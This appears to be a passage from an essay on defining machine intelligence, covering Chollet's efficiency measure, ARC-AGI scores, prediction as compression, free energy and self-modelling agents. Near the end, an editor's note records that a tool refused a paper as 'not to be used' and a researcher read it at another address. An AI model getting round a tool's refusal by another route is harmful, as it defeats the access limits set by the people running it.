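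The premises are hard to dispute, but they show only that skill is weak evidence of an ability to learn. Defining intelligence as that ability is a further step. Chollet offers his definition as a useful goal for research, not as the one true definition, so he is betting that it will be fruitful in Carnap's sense.

### The structure of the definition

Chollet defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". Each task in the scope contributes roughly this amount:

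skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

- Skill is the level of performance that the system reaches on the task.
- Generalization difficulty is how far the behavior that succeeds in the test differs from the simplest behavior that would have been perfect in training. If the simplest behavior also succeeds in the test, the difficulty is zero.
- Priors are the share of a solution that the system already contained before training.
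- Experience is the relevant and new information that the system receives during training. Repeating a lesson that it has already absorbed adds nothing, but repetitions that a slow learner needs all count.

The system's intelligence is the average over all tasks in the scope, weighted by how much the evaluator values each task. Chollet measures the last three quantities with Kolmogorov complexity, as fractions of the length of the shortest program that solves the task, so nobody can calculate the result exactly. The same is true of Legg and Hutter's formula.

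Suppose that three systems reach the same skill at a game, which we can set at 1:

| System | Priors | Experience | Generalization difficulty | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Slow learner | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| System with a nearly complete built-in solution | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

All three systems play equally well, but on this task the quick learner counts as four times as intelligent as the slow one and ten times as intelligent as the third. Built-in knowledge lowers the result in two ways. It increases the denominator, and it reduces the generalization difficulty, which covers only what neither the training nor the original system supplied.

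The formula counts only information, so a system that learns from three examples gets no lower a score if it needs a month of computing. Chollet mentions that one could also include efficiency in computation, time, energy and risk. In practice, he recommends comparing systems that can learn the same tasks and start with similar knowledge. The most intelligent is the one that reaches a fixed level of skill with the least experience.

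By this definition, a chess engine and a weather model whose makers wrote its equations both have almost no intelligence. How intelligent a language model is depends on whether the learner is taken to be the training procedure or the finished model. The training procedure needed an enormous amount of text. The finished model can learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, but then everything it absorbed in pretraining counts as priors. Post-training makes the model more skilled, but makes it more intelligent only if it then needs less help with tasks its developers did not foresee.

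The new employee does better under this definition than under any that tests current skill, because she improves quickly with little instruction. But her schooling is also prior knowledge, so a fair comparison would have to count it as well as the model's pretraining.

*On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) argues that intelligence does not require learning. If a language model reliably solves some kind of problem, and we fix its parameters and remove all randomness, it can no longer learn, but its answers are as good as before. The paper therefore counts it as intelligent in that domain and treats learning efficiency as a separate dimension. Chollet would credit the intelligence to the process that produced the model. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, takes the intermediate position that learning efficiently is one manifestation of intelligence,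 but probably not all that people mean by the word.

The choice between these views depends on the purpose. An employer with a fixed set of problems can use the frozen model without caring how it became able to solve them. Someone forecasting whether AI will be able to do jobs that don't exist yet has more reason to care about learning.

### How the ARC-AGI tests apply the idea

Chollet's paper also introduced a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of colored grids. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, for example by completing a symmetrical pattern or sliding one shape until it touches another. The test-taker has to infer the rule and draw the right output for a new grid, with three attempts and no credit for a nearly correct answer.

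The design follows from the definition. Chollet made the original 1,000 puzzles all different and kept 200 of them private to limit the value of practice. He also limited the value of acquired knowledge by using no language and assuming only what psychologists think people are born with: the expectations that objects persist and move as wholes and that some things pursue goals, and a basic sense of small numbers and geometry.

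Chollet also listed the test's weaknesses. He had not measured how much generalization each puzzle required, and he had no evidence that scores predicted anything outside the test. He thought the format was too static. He suggested letting test-takers ask for new examples, receive feedback and try again, and scoring them on how much feedback they needed.

The later versions moved in that direction. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), ARC-AGI-2 kept the grids but made the rules more complex by combining simpler ones. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small games without instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people take, so it measures efficiency as well as success. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that people could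 solve every game and that the best AI systems scored below 1%.

Scores on both newer tests rose quickly. At the end of 2025, the winning entry in the ARC-AGI-2 competition scored 24%, at a computing cost of $0.20 per puzzle (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). Commercial models scored higher but cost more. ARC Prize (2025) listed 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle for Claude Opus 4.5, and 54% at $30 for a system built on Gemini 3 Pro. A year later, four teams in the competition passed 85%, and the winner reached 91.25% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

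OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol still scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the result scandalous. The table gives later scores, with the cost of the whole test where ARC Prize published it. In the standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it saves.

| Model | Results published | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
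| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% ($26,098) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |

Astra was cheaper to run when it did more thinking. With the standard harness, it scored 38.6% at medium effort for $48,090, and 62.7% at maximum effort for about half that cost. The maximum-effort run cost less because Astra finished the games in fewer actions and so needed fewer calls to the model.

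Systems with much smaller budgets can now score well too. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the competition's public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard with an openly available language model, a single graphics processor, nine hours and no internet access. The agent tries a few actions, records in files which rules it has confirmed and which it has ruled out, and consults these files later. It does not adjust the model's parameters on the test games.

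### What the high scores show

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Astra took fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels, so it appears to meet the efficiency standard within this family of games. The result does not establish AGI by ARC Prize's definition, because short puzzle games are a small part of "any skill" and the action count covers only what happens during the test.

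The second gap is more serious, because Chollet's formula divides by all prior knowledge and experience. Astra had trained on a vast amount of data before it played the games. Developers had also known the format since ARC Prize previewed it in July 2025 and could have trained their models on similar games. Chollet wrote in 2019 that nobody should use such a test on systems with more built-in knowledge than the test assumes, which excludes every large language model. Prior knowledge makes low scores more informative than high ones, because a model that fails despite all its training is clearly a poor learner of such tasks, while one that succeeds may be a good learner or may have needed to learn very little.

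Systems that start with far less still score far below full marks. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small neural network from scratch on the puzzles alone, in an hour and a half. It scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Vakde considers the benchmark unsolved for anyone who cares about learning from little data. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger used no neural network and scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. Their score is close to that of the third-placed entry in the 2025 competition, although that entry was tested on a different set of puzzles. Their cost per puzzle was less than a five-thousandth of the winner's. Their program contains hand-written pattern detectors, which count as priors.

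ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* measures efficiency by plotting scores against cost per task. This cost is an imperfect substitute for efficiency as Chollet defines it, because it includes computation during the test, which his formula ignores, but not pretraining, whose results the formula counts.

One objection is that evolution also gave people a long preparation. Chollet answers that evolution can write only a limited amount of knowledge into genes, and that humans share most of it with other primates. A second, practical objection is that developers pretrain a model once and can then use it for any number of new tasks. Someone who wants to know how fast AI will spread through the economy can therefore reasonably disregard pretraining and take the high scores at face value. But pretraining has to be counted when judging whether machines learn as people do.

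The choice of harness raises a similar question about what the test measures. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of GPT-5.6's poor result to the official harness. Of the two settings, one let the model keep its earlier reasoning, and the other condensed long histories to fit into its working memory. The gains from these settings count under Chollet's definition, which applies to the whole system, memory included. A person who forgot her reasoning after each move would also play badly. The official harness is better for comparing developers' models on equal terms, but the higher scores are the relevant ones for judging whether AI systems can master unfamiliar games.

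A score can't refute a definition, but it can count against a prediction attached to it. Chollet predicted, while calling the idea highly speculative, that a program with human-level results on ARC could learn a wide range of tasks from a handful of demonstrations. The evidence so far is mixed. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the everyday work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. According to Faisal, however, the ARC Prize team sees the abilities that the games require, such as planning and exploration, in the year's advances in mathematics. These advances include the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. The ability that ARC tests seems to carry over better to problems with a precise statement and a checkable answer than to ordinary office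 work.

The same dispute arose earlier over OpenAI's o3. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked whether o3's success on the first ARC test showed intelligence or only the limits of the test, and proposed another benchmark. ARC Prize is preparing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. Each new version concentrates on what current systems cannot do, so first scores are almost certain to be low and provide little evidence about how far away AGI is.

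### Is any intelligence general?

Chollet thinks that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense, and he compares it to physical fitness. The human body evolved for the savanna and turns out to be good for swimming and climbing mountains too, but it would be useless on almost any other planet. The mind has similar limits. People are very good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb when asked for the longest route.

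The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, seems to support a stronger claim, that no system can be general at all. According to the theorem, any two optimization algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems, with each problem weighted equally. The reasoning is easiest to see in a version about prediction. Suppose a lamp has been on for three minutes. It could be on or off in the fourth, and if we weight both sequences equally, either prediction is right half the time. Averaged over all possible sequences, no method of prediction beats a coin toss.

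The theorem proves that a learner must make assumptions about its problems, and that every assumption that helps with some problems hurts with others. It does not show that general intelligence is impossible, because the problems anyone actually faces are not a uniform sample of all possible ones. Most possible sequences are random noise, whereas the real world follows regular laws. If the uniform average were the right standard, a scientist would learn no better than someone who guesses. The theorem does not settle how many real problems a single set of assumptions can handle, which is an empirical question.

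In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, put more weight on the theorem. They use it to argue that no AI could be good at every computable task, and they reject Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible. But the theorem does not apply to Legg and Hutter's measure, which gives simple environments more weight than complex ones. Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system that divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. This assumes that work on one task does not help with the others. They acknowledge that training on several tasks helps when the tasks share a structure, and that it can also make performance worse.

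In December 2025 the dispute became public on X. LeCun had said that human intelligence is not general. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general with universal intelligence. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, who give LeCun's side, Hassabis argued that brains are general in the same sense as a Turing machine, an idealized computer, because they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Elon Musk posted that Hassabis was right. Goldfeder and colleagues respond that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, and that we feel general because we cannot see our own blind spots.

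Each side has a point, but neither standard is useful for defining AGI. An ordinary laptop with unlimited memory could also compute anything computable, so this kind of universality does not distinguish an intelligent system from any other computer. LeCun's fraction is weak evidence against human generality, because nearly all possible functions are patternless and useless to everyone, and being unable to learn them is no real limitation. Useful tasks that people do badly are better evidence for his side. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but it is no longer hard to write a program that beats him. Whether people count as general depends on which tasks one includes, as Chollet says. A forecast of AGI therefore has to state which tasks it means.

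Goldfeder and colleagues propose a different goal, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). Such an AI could adapt to exceed people at any task they can do, and to perform useful tasks outside the human domain. They measure it by how fast it learns new skills. They sort definitions of AGI by whether a system must already be able to do tasks or only be able to learn them, and by which tasks count. They argue that a definition based on performance requires testing an ever-growing list of tasks, whereas one based on learning already provides a measure, the speed of learning. They expect specialized systems to come closest to SAI.

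Goldfeder and colleagues say that their definition is closest to Chollet's, but they object to his use of the word "general" and to human performance as the benchmark. The first objection is largely about wording, though they reply that wording matters when it names the goal of a whole field. The second affects which systems qualify. A system that learned every human task to a superhuman level, but needed a thousand times as much experience as a person, could qualify as SAI but would not meet ARC Prize's definition of AGI. ARC Prize's definition would instead include a system that learned as efficiently as people do but never surpassed them, which would not be SAI. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave open which tasks outside the human domain are useful enough to count, so their target is less exact than it looks.

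### The speed of learning depends on where one measures it

Any definition based on the speed of learning has to account for how that speed changes as the learner improves. People usually learn fastest when they are far from mastery and more slowly as they approach it, according to *Mathematical model bridges disparate timescales of lifelong learning* (2022). Suppose a novice starts at zero on a 100-point scale and closes 10% of the remaining gap to mastery every hour. She gains 10 points in the first hour. A more talented colleague closes 20% of the gap every hour but is already at 80, so he gains only 4. Measured in points per hour, the worse learner seems more than twice as fast.

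One remedy is to compare the fractions, 10% and 20%, instead of the points. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) does something similar by describing each curve of a given shape with a single rate. But the shape depends on how the learner is scored. If a tester records only whether each answer passes, instead of the size of the errors, a curve that rose fastest at the start can instead start slowly and rise fastest in the middle. Steady improvement can therefore look like a sudden leap on an all-or-nothing test such as the ARC grid puzzles.

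Real learners also do not improve at a constant rate. They often plateau after mastering a strategy that works but is not the best one. Many then get briefly worse while they change their approach, before improving again.

Chollet's rule compares how much experience each system needs to reach a fixed level of skill, which avoids the problem of different starting points if both systems begin with similar knowledge. Evaluators still have to choose the level, and the choice can change which system ranks higher. If one system reaches 60% in an hour and then stays there for ten hours, while another takes three hours to reach 60% and five to reach 90%, the first is the better learner at a threshold of 60% and the second at a threshold of 90%. SAI has an obvious threshold for human tasks, which is to do better than people, but it has none for tasks that no person can do, so speed of learning alone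 cannot rank two systems on those tasks.

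## Intelligence as prediction and compression

Predictive definitions treat the ability to anticipate what happens next as the core of intelligence. Someone new to a game, for example, has to learn what her moves will cause. In *What is Intelligence?*, Agüera y Arcas (2025) argues that intelligence is equivalent to good prediction, not merely a side effect of it. The book's preface traces the idea to the German scientist Hermann von Helmholtz in the 1860s.

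Supporters often run together three claims:

- Brains mainly make predictions.
- Training a system to predict is enough to make it intelligent.
- Intelligence is the ability to predict.

These claims need different evidence. A car's engine mainly burns fuel, but burning fuel is not enough to move a car, and movement is not defined as burning fuel. Conversely, training on prediction might produce an intelligent machine even if brains work in some other way. Only the last claim is a definition. Discoveries about brains or language models can make it more or less fruitful, in Carnap's sense, but cannot prove it.

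### How a brain might work by prediction

Neuroscientists call the main theory of this kind predictive processing. According to Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens (2025), in *Rethinking intelligent behaviour through the lens of accurate prediction*, its central idea is that the brain works to reduce the difference between the sensory signals it predicts and those it receives. Suppose that someone looks for a cup in a dim kitchen:

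1. Higher levels of the brain hold a guess about what is out there, such as a cup 30 cm away.
2. They use the guess to predict what the lower levels, which are closer to the senses, should register.
3. The lower levels compare this prediction with the incoming signal and pass up only the difference. If the eyes indicate 36 cm, the error is 6 cm.
4. The higher levels revise the guess to reduce the error, and the cycle repeats.

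How far the guess moves depends on the precision of each source, which is the inverse of its variance. The new guess is the old one plus a fraction of the error, equal to the precision of the senses divided by the combined precision of the senses and the guess. If the guess has a standard deviation of 2 cm and vision in the dim kitchen has one of 4 cm, the precisions are 1/4 and 1/16, so the guess moves by a fifth of the error, to 31.2 cm. With the light on, vision might have a standard deviation of 1 cm, and the guess would move by four fifths of the error, to 34.8 cm.

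The brain can also reduce a prediction error by acting. Agüera y Arcas and Manyika's *AI Is Evolving — And Changing Our Understanding Of Intelligence* describes how a person reaching for a cup predicts each stage of the movement and compares the prediction with feedback from the arm. On this theory, the person predicts that their hand will be on the cup, and the muscles move the arm until the prediction comes true.

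The free-energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed, is broader. It starts from the fact that an organism can survive only in a small range of states. A fish has to stay in water, for example. Friston treats these states as the ones that the organism's model makes probable, so that staying alive means avoiding improbable sensations. The surprise of a sensation s is −log₂ p(s), where p(s) is its probability according to the model. An organism cannot easily calculate this, because it would have to consider every possible cause of the sensation. It can instead reduce a quantity that is never smaller than the surprise:

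free energy = −log₂ p(s) + D

D measures how far the organism's belief about the cause is from the best belief its model allows, and is never negative. If a sensation has a probability of 1/8, its surprise is 3 bits, and if D is 1 bit, the free energy is 3 + 1 = 4 bits. Better perception can remove that 1 bit. The organism can get below 3 bits only by acting to change what it senses, or by gradually changing its model through learning.

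Critics of the free-energy principle ask why an organism that avoids surprise does not stay in a dark, silent room forever. Defenders answer that the organism's model also predicts food, water and a steady body temperature, so hunger would soon make the room surprising. This answer works, but it changes the meaning of "prediction". If a person with a fever "predicts" a temperature of 37°C, the number is a poor forecast but works as a goal, like the setting on a thermostat. The principle therefore offers less support than it seems to for defining intelligence as accurate forecasting.

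Predictive processing is a theory about brains, and it is also separate from the free-energy principle, which is supposed to apply to every living thing. Some philosophers think the brain carries out the free-energy principle through predictive processing, but Poth and colleagues cite others who find no simple logical equivalence between free energy and prediction error. Researchers also disagree about whether the brain builds a detailed inner model of the world or mainly regulates the body's interactions with it.

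There is good evidence that brains make predictions. When people hear a series of identical tones and then a different one, electrodes on the scalp pick up a distinctive response to the odd tone. Many researchers interpret this response as a prediction error, though part of it may come from neurons that respond less and less to a repeated sound. It is much harder to show that prediction is most of what brains do. Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025) reports a talk in which Agüera y Arcas said that prediction accounts for most of the brain's computation. But a theory that describes perception, movement, memory and attention all as prediction can fit almost any finding, so its breadth is weak evidence for it. And if every brain reduces prediction error, that alone does not explain why some animals are more intelligent than others.

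### Why better prediction means a shorter file

The case that prediction is enough for intelligence rests mainly on language models. In 2021 Google's LaMDA, which had learned to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, could hold a conversation and pass many aptitude tests. Agüera y Arcas writes that nobody had expected this from a next-word predictor. In an interview with the Poggio Lab, he compared the field today to the age of steam before physicists understood heat, because engineers can build the machines but lack the theory.

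Information theory supplies part of that theory, because predicting a text well and compressing it into a small file are mathematically the same task. Suppose a sender and a receiver have the same prediction program. Before each word, the program assigns a probability to every possible next word. The sender then transmits a string of zeros and ones that identifies the actual word.

Likely words should get short strings, but not every string can be short. If the string for one word is 0, no other string can start with 0, or the receiver could not tell where a word ends. That one-bit string has used up half of all possible strings. A two-bit string uses up a quarter, and a string of L bits uses up 2^(−L). These shares cannot add up to more than 1, and neither can probabilities. The most efficient code gives each word a share equal to its probability p, so that 2^(−L) = p. Therefore:

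L = −log₂ p

If the program gave the next word a probability of 1/2, encoding the word takes 1 bit, and if it gave the word a probability of 1/16, encoding it takes 4 bits. A text of 1,000 words would take 1,000 bits at the first rate and 4,000 at the second. Most probabilities do not give a whole number of bits, but arithmetic coding encodes the whole text as one string, which adds at most about two bits in total.

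Conversely, a good compressor can serve as a good predictor. If a compressed file would grow by 3 bits with "Paris" as the next word and by 6 bits with "Lyon", the compression program in effect assigns "Paris" eight times the probability of "Lyon".

Overconfidence makes the compressed file longer. The results of a fair coin take 1 bit per toss to encode if the predictor gives heads a probability of 1/2. If it gives heads 3/4, each head takes only 0.42 bits but each tail takes 2, for an average of about 1.21. No predictor can average less than 1 bit per toss, because heads and tails are equally likely every time.

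Loss is this cost averaged over the tokens of a text. If a model gives one token a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/16, the total is 5 bits and the loss is 2.5 bits per token. Perplexity expresses the same quantity as a number of choices:

perplexity = 2^loss

The perplexity here is 2^2.5, or about 5.7, which means the model was as uncertain on average as if it had to choose among 5.7 equally likely tokens. Developers usually use natural logarithms, so they would report the same loss as 1.73 nats and calculate perplexity as e^1.73. Comparing two models is fair only if both predict the same text, and loss per token also depends on how each model divides the text into tokens.

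### The ideal predictor

Better predictions require better knowledge of whatever produced the text. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff worked out what a predictor with unlimited computing power should do. It considers every program whose output begins with the data so far and gives each one a weight of 2^(−length), so a program one bit longer counts half as much. The probability of each possible next symbol is the share of the total weight belonging to programs that print it next.

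Suppose that only two programs could have produced the sequence 0101010101. One is 10 bits long and repeats "01" forever. The other is 20 bits long and prints these ten digits from storage, then only ones. Both fit the data, but the shorter one has 2^10, or 1,024, times the weight, so the next digit would be 0 with a probability of 99.9%. A 1 would rule out the shorter program and leave all the weight on the longer one.

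Solomonoff induction also works when the data are partly random. Suppose the shortest program for calculating the true probabilities is 1,000 bits long. On average, Solomonoff's predictor needs at most about 1,000 more bits to encode the data than a predictor that used those probabilities from the start. This limit applies to the total over an endless sequence, so the average excess per symbol falls toward zero. Nobody has to specify the kind of pattern in advance, as long as some program can calculate it.

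Nobody can build such a predictor, for the same reason that nobody can calculate Kolmogorov complexity. But the idea connects the predictive definition with the earlier ones. Legg and Hutter's formula uses the same weights but counts rewards instead of bits. The total length of the compressed file also reflects the speed of learning, because a system that takes longer to find a pattern makes more errors, which lengthen the file.

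Goertzel (2012), in *Are Prediction and Reward Relevant to Superintelligences?*, accepts that smarter people tend to predict better and that prediction is very useful for achieving goals. He questions whether the mathematics justifies extending this connection between intelligence and prediction far beyond human and animal life. Solomonoff's theorem proves that his method predicts well, but not that prediction must be the main activity of every intelligent system.

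### Does compression rule out memorization?

A real predictor has limited memory and computing power, and it might score well by storing surface patterns without finding the rules behind them. The usual reply is that compression penalizes memorization, because the receiver also needs the predictor. The full cost of a text is therefore:

total length = length of the predictor + length of the text when encoded with it

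A file with the answers to all 810,000 sums of two three-digit numbers takes up roughly 9 million bits, at about 11 bits per answer. A predictor that stores every answer makes no errors, but it is about as long as the file, so it doesn't compress anything. A program that can add also makes no errors, might need only a few thousand bits, and can add four-digit numbers as well.

A language model's billions of parameters do not have to add to the length of the compressed file, because the sender does not have to transmit them. The sender and receiver can start with the same untrained model and train it in the same way on each passage after the receiver has decoded it. The model then has to predict every passage before training on it, and the length of the file is the sum of those losses. Memorizing a passage helps only if the same text comes up again. This makes the reply fairly strong for a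 model that goes through its training data once. The reply is weaker if developers use the same text several times, since the later losses may partly reflect memory.

The reply establishes that a predictor which only memorizes will compress new text badly, but a predictor can compress well without having found the underlying rules. Memorization works well when the same material recurs, as famous quotations and standard legal clauses do. A predictor can also save many bits through shallow regularities such as spelling and common phrases. And it can miss a simple rule completely. A computer's random number generator can produce a million digits from a short program and a starting number, yet a predictor that looks for statistical patterns will probably find none and will need the full number of bits to encode every digit.

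The number of bits saved is also a poor measure of how much an improvement matters. Suppose a 1,000-word argument takes 3,000 bits to encode, and its conclusion depends on one word. A model that learns to follow the argument might raise the probability of that word from 1/16 to 1/2, which saves 3 bits, or 0.1% of the total. Learning the author's style slightly better could save more. Low loss is therefore good evidence that a model has learned a great deal about its text, but weak evidence that it has learned any particular skill.

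### Is prediction enough?

Agüera y Arcas and Manyika go further and write that next-token prediction alone, at massive scale, "solved" intelligence. They give a good reason to expect it to produce broad abilities. Pretraining does not specify a task, so the model learns whatever helps it predict language, sound or images, and users can then direct it to tasks that nobody planned.

But "alone" is too strong, because the same essay says that developers usually add fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to improve particular skills. In another essay from 2025, Agüera y Arcas conceded that AI still made elementary mistakes in reasoning and had not yet extended human knowledge on its own. AI has since contributed to major advances in mathematics. That removes one of his reservations, but it does not show that prediction was enough, because today's leading models have also had extensive reinforcement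 learning. Models that have only been pretrained would provide the clearest evidence, and their abilities are broad but hard to use.

How much a system learns from prediction also depends on what it predicts. Even the largest model, trained on tosses of a fair coin, would learn only that the coin is fair. Language models learn from text that intelligent people wrote, and to predict it they have to reproduce some of the knowledge and reasoning behind it. Their success therefore supports the narrower claim that a large enough system can acquire much of human intelligence by learning to predict what people write.

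### Is intelligence the same thing as prediction?

In the Antikythera text, Agüera y Arcas formally defines intelligence as "the ability to model, predict, and influence one's future", which is broader than his slogan. A system that predicts perfectly but influences nothing, such as a weather model, meets only part of this definition. He also considers every living organism intelligent to some degree, since each must anticipate and influence its surroundings to stay alive. Thirst, for example, is a prediction that evolution built into animals, because those that could not anticipate their need for water died out.

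He defends the idea that machines can be intelligent by appealing to function. An artificial kidney made of carbon nanotubes would be a real kidney if it did a kidney's work. In the same way, he argues, a machine that behaves intelligently in every test is intelligent. This is a strong reply to people who accept that a machine passes every test and still deny its intelligence because of how it works. But it does not show that the relevant function is prediction. Someone who defines intelligence as competence can use the same argument, arguably with more justification, since prediction may be only one way of producing competent behavior.

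His team at Google also ran an experiment on the origin of life. They filled a simulated world with random 64-byte strings, in which 8 of the 256 possible byte values were instructions in a simple programming language. The computer repeatedly picked two strings at random, joined them, ran the result as a program and separated them again. After a few million rounds, self-copying strings appeared. This is evidence that something like reproduction can arise from random computation, but it is not direct evidence about intelligence, because a string can copy itself without predicting anything.

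In *Intelligence as Accurate Prediction*, Tjøstheim and Stephens (2022) make the more careful claim that accurate prediction *approximates* intelligence, and they support it with evidence from animals. They divide accuracy into truth and precision. A lion that expects prey at a watering hole makes a true prediction if prey comes. The prediction is also precise if the lion expects antelopes in the morning and they come then.

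Their main argument is that nerves and muscles are slow, so an animal that reacted only to the present would always be late. A lion has to aim for where the antelope will be, just as an anti-aircraft gunner aims ahead of the plane. Catching prey that can change direction unpredictably is harder than climbing a fallen tree, and so requires better prediction.

Tjøstheim and Stephens define general intelligence as the ability to carry predictions from one context to another. To do this, an animal has to ignore details that belong only to the old context, which makes its predictions less precise but useful in more places. It also has to be able to try out actions in its mind. They cite a study in which city finches did better than country finches both at solving problems and at unlearning a rule that had stopped working. Cities change quickly, so a bird there gains more from flexible predictions.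 The jumping spider *Portia* has a brain that would fit on the head of a pin, yet it plans detours and adjusts its vibrations on another spider's web to suit the individual it is hunting. It seems to learn little, however, so Tjøstheim and Stephens rate its intelligence as high for a spider but not very general.

These cases are consistent with the theory but do not favor it over other accounts of intelligence. The finch study measured problem solving and relearning, which count as intelligence in their own right under definitions based on competence or learning. Evolution also does not always favor accuracy. An antelope that runs from every rustle in the grass is usually wrong about the lion, but it may outlive one that waits for better evidence, because a needless sprint does much less harm than failing to flee a lion.

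Intelligence tests provide some further support. In *P*, Gamez (2025) proposes a universal measure of predictive intelligence. He points out that many test questions require people to continue a series of numbers or shapes, and that performance on one such test is closely linked to general intelligence. But performance on most mental tests is linked to general intelligence (the g factor), so this link does not show that prediction is the common cause.

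Tjøstheim and Stephens acknowledge that prediction does not fully cover self-control, motivation, creativity or practical skill. In their later paper with Poth, they describe intelligent behavior as adaptive control that prediction makes possible. They also argue that language models predict well in the abstract but have trouble adapting their knowledge to a particular situation, which animals do through direct contact with the world.

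If intelligence were only accurate prediction, some of the five test cases would give odd results. The pretrained language model would score very well. Training it to act as an agent could even make it less intelligent, because such training often makes a model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. A chess engine, much like *Portia*, would be an excellent predictor in a very narrow domain. The new employee would score low at first and improve quickly, so her result would depend on whether it counted her errors over the first week or over her whole career.

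*Note to the editor, not part of the section: I left out SuperARC. The researcher's note says that the tool refused this paper as "not to be used", that the researcher then read it at another address, and that you were to confirm its use. I found no confirmation. If you clear it, it belongs after the discussion of memorization.*

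## Predicting oneself as well as the world

An agent usually has to include itself in its predictions, because its actions partly determine what it observes next. A predictor that ignores those actions will also be wrong about the world around the agent. Some predictive definitions of intelligence therefore require a self-model, the part of a system's predictions that concerns its own actions, abilities and limits. A weather model can do without one because the atmosphere does not react to its forecasts.

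Suppose a driver wants to change lanes. If she signals, the car behind her in the next lane slows down 90% of the time, and if she does not, it slows down 10% of the time. A predictor that ignores whether she signals, and has seen the car slow down half the time, can only predict 50%, which gives a log loss of 1 bit each time. Taking her signal into account reduces the average loss to 0.47 bits.

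Knowing how traffic reacts to a signal is still knowledge of the world. The driver needs a model of herself to predict what the other car will do before she has decided whether to signal. Suppose the other car is 90% likely to slow down if she signals and 10% likely if she doesn't. If she is 90% likely to signal before the next exit, the chance that the other car will slow down is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. She also has to know her limits, because if she overestimates how fast she can brake, her forecast of the gap between the cars will be wrong.

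Vision depends on self-prediction too. The image on the retina jumps whenever the eyes move, yet the world seems to stay still. Helmholtz noticed that the world does appear to move if you cover one eye and press gently on the other through its lid. Antikythera's *Ourselves*, a chapter of Agüera y Arcas's book, explains that the brain normally uses a copy of the signals to the eye muscles to predict how the image will shift. A push from a finger comes without such a signal, so the shift looks like movement in the world. Neuroscientists have since found these copies for all kinds of movement and in many species.

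Skill does not always require a self-model, however. In Go, both players see the whole board, and the best move depends only on the position and the rules. AlphaGo plans afresh on every turn, and Antikythera's *Other Minds* points out that it has no model of itself or of its opponent's psychology. It occasionally makes a move to set up a distant opportunity and then fails to find that opportunity again. A self-model matters more when information is hidden and others react to what the agent does.

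### AIXI stands outside its world

AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, never includes itself in the world it predicts. It considers every program that could be its environment, but none of these programs describes AIXI itself. It gives simpler programs more weight, as in Solomonoff induction, and after each action it raises the weights of the programs that made the resulting observation and reward likely. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward over the whole future. AIXI is like a person playing a video game, whose choices affect the game but who is not part of its code.

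This separation causes trouble when the environment contains another AIXI. No program can carry out AIXI's calculations, so the first AIXI does not consider worlds that contain a second. Its predictions may therefore stay inaccurate, however much evidence it collects.

Self-AIXI, a variant that Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, does predict its own actions. But it keeps its hypotheses about itself separate from those about the world. It treats its actions as evidence only about itself and its observations as evidence only about the world.

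### Agents that belong to the world they predict

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, combined the two sets of hypotheses. Their co-authors include both Hutter and Agüera y Arcas. In their framework, each hypothesis is a "universe", which gives probabilities for the agent's actions as well as for its observations. The agent repeats four steps:

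1. It uses the weighted average of its hypotheses to predict what would follow each possible action, and chooses one.
2. It multiplies the weight of each universe by the probability that this universe gave to the chosen action, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. It receives an observation and a reward.
4. It updates the weights in the same way for the observation and reward.

Step 2, which has no equivalent in AIXI, treats the agent's own choice as evidence about the world it lives in. This is reasonable if the world contains similar agents, such as two copies of the same AI model, because what one copy does is a good clue to what the other will do.

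The standard illustration is a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, with these rewards for the agent:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

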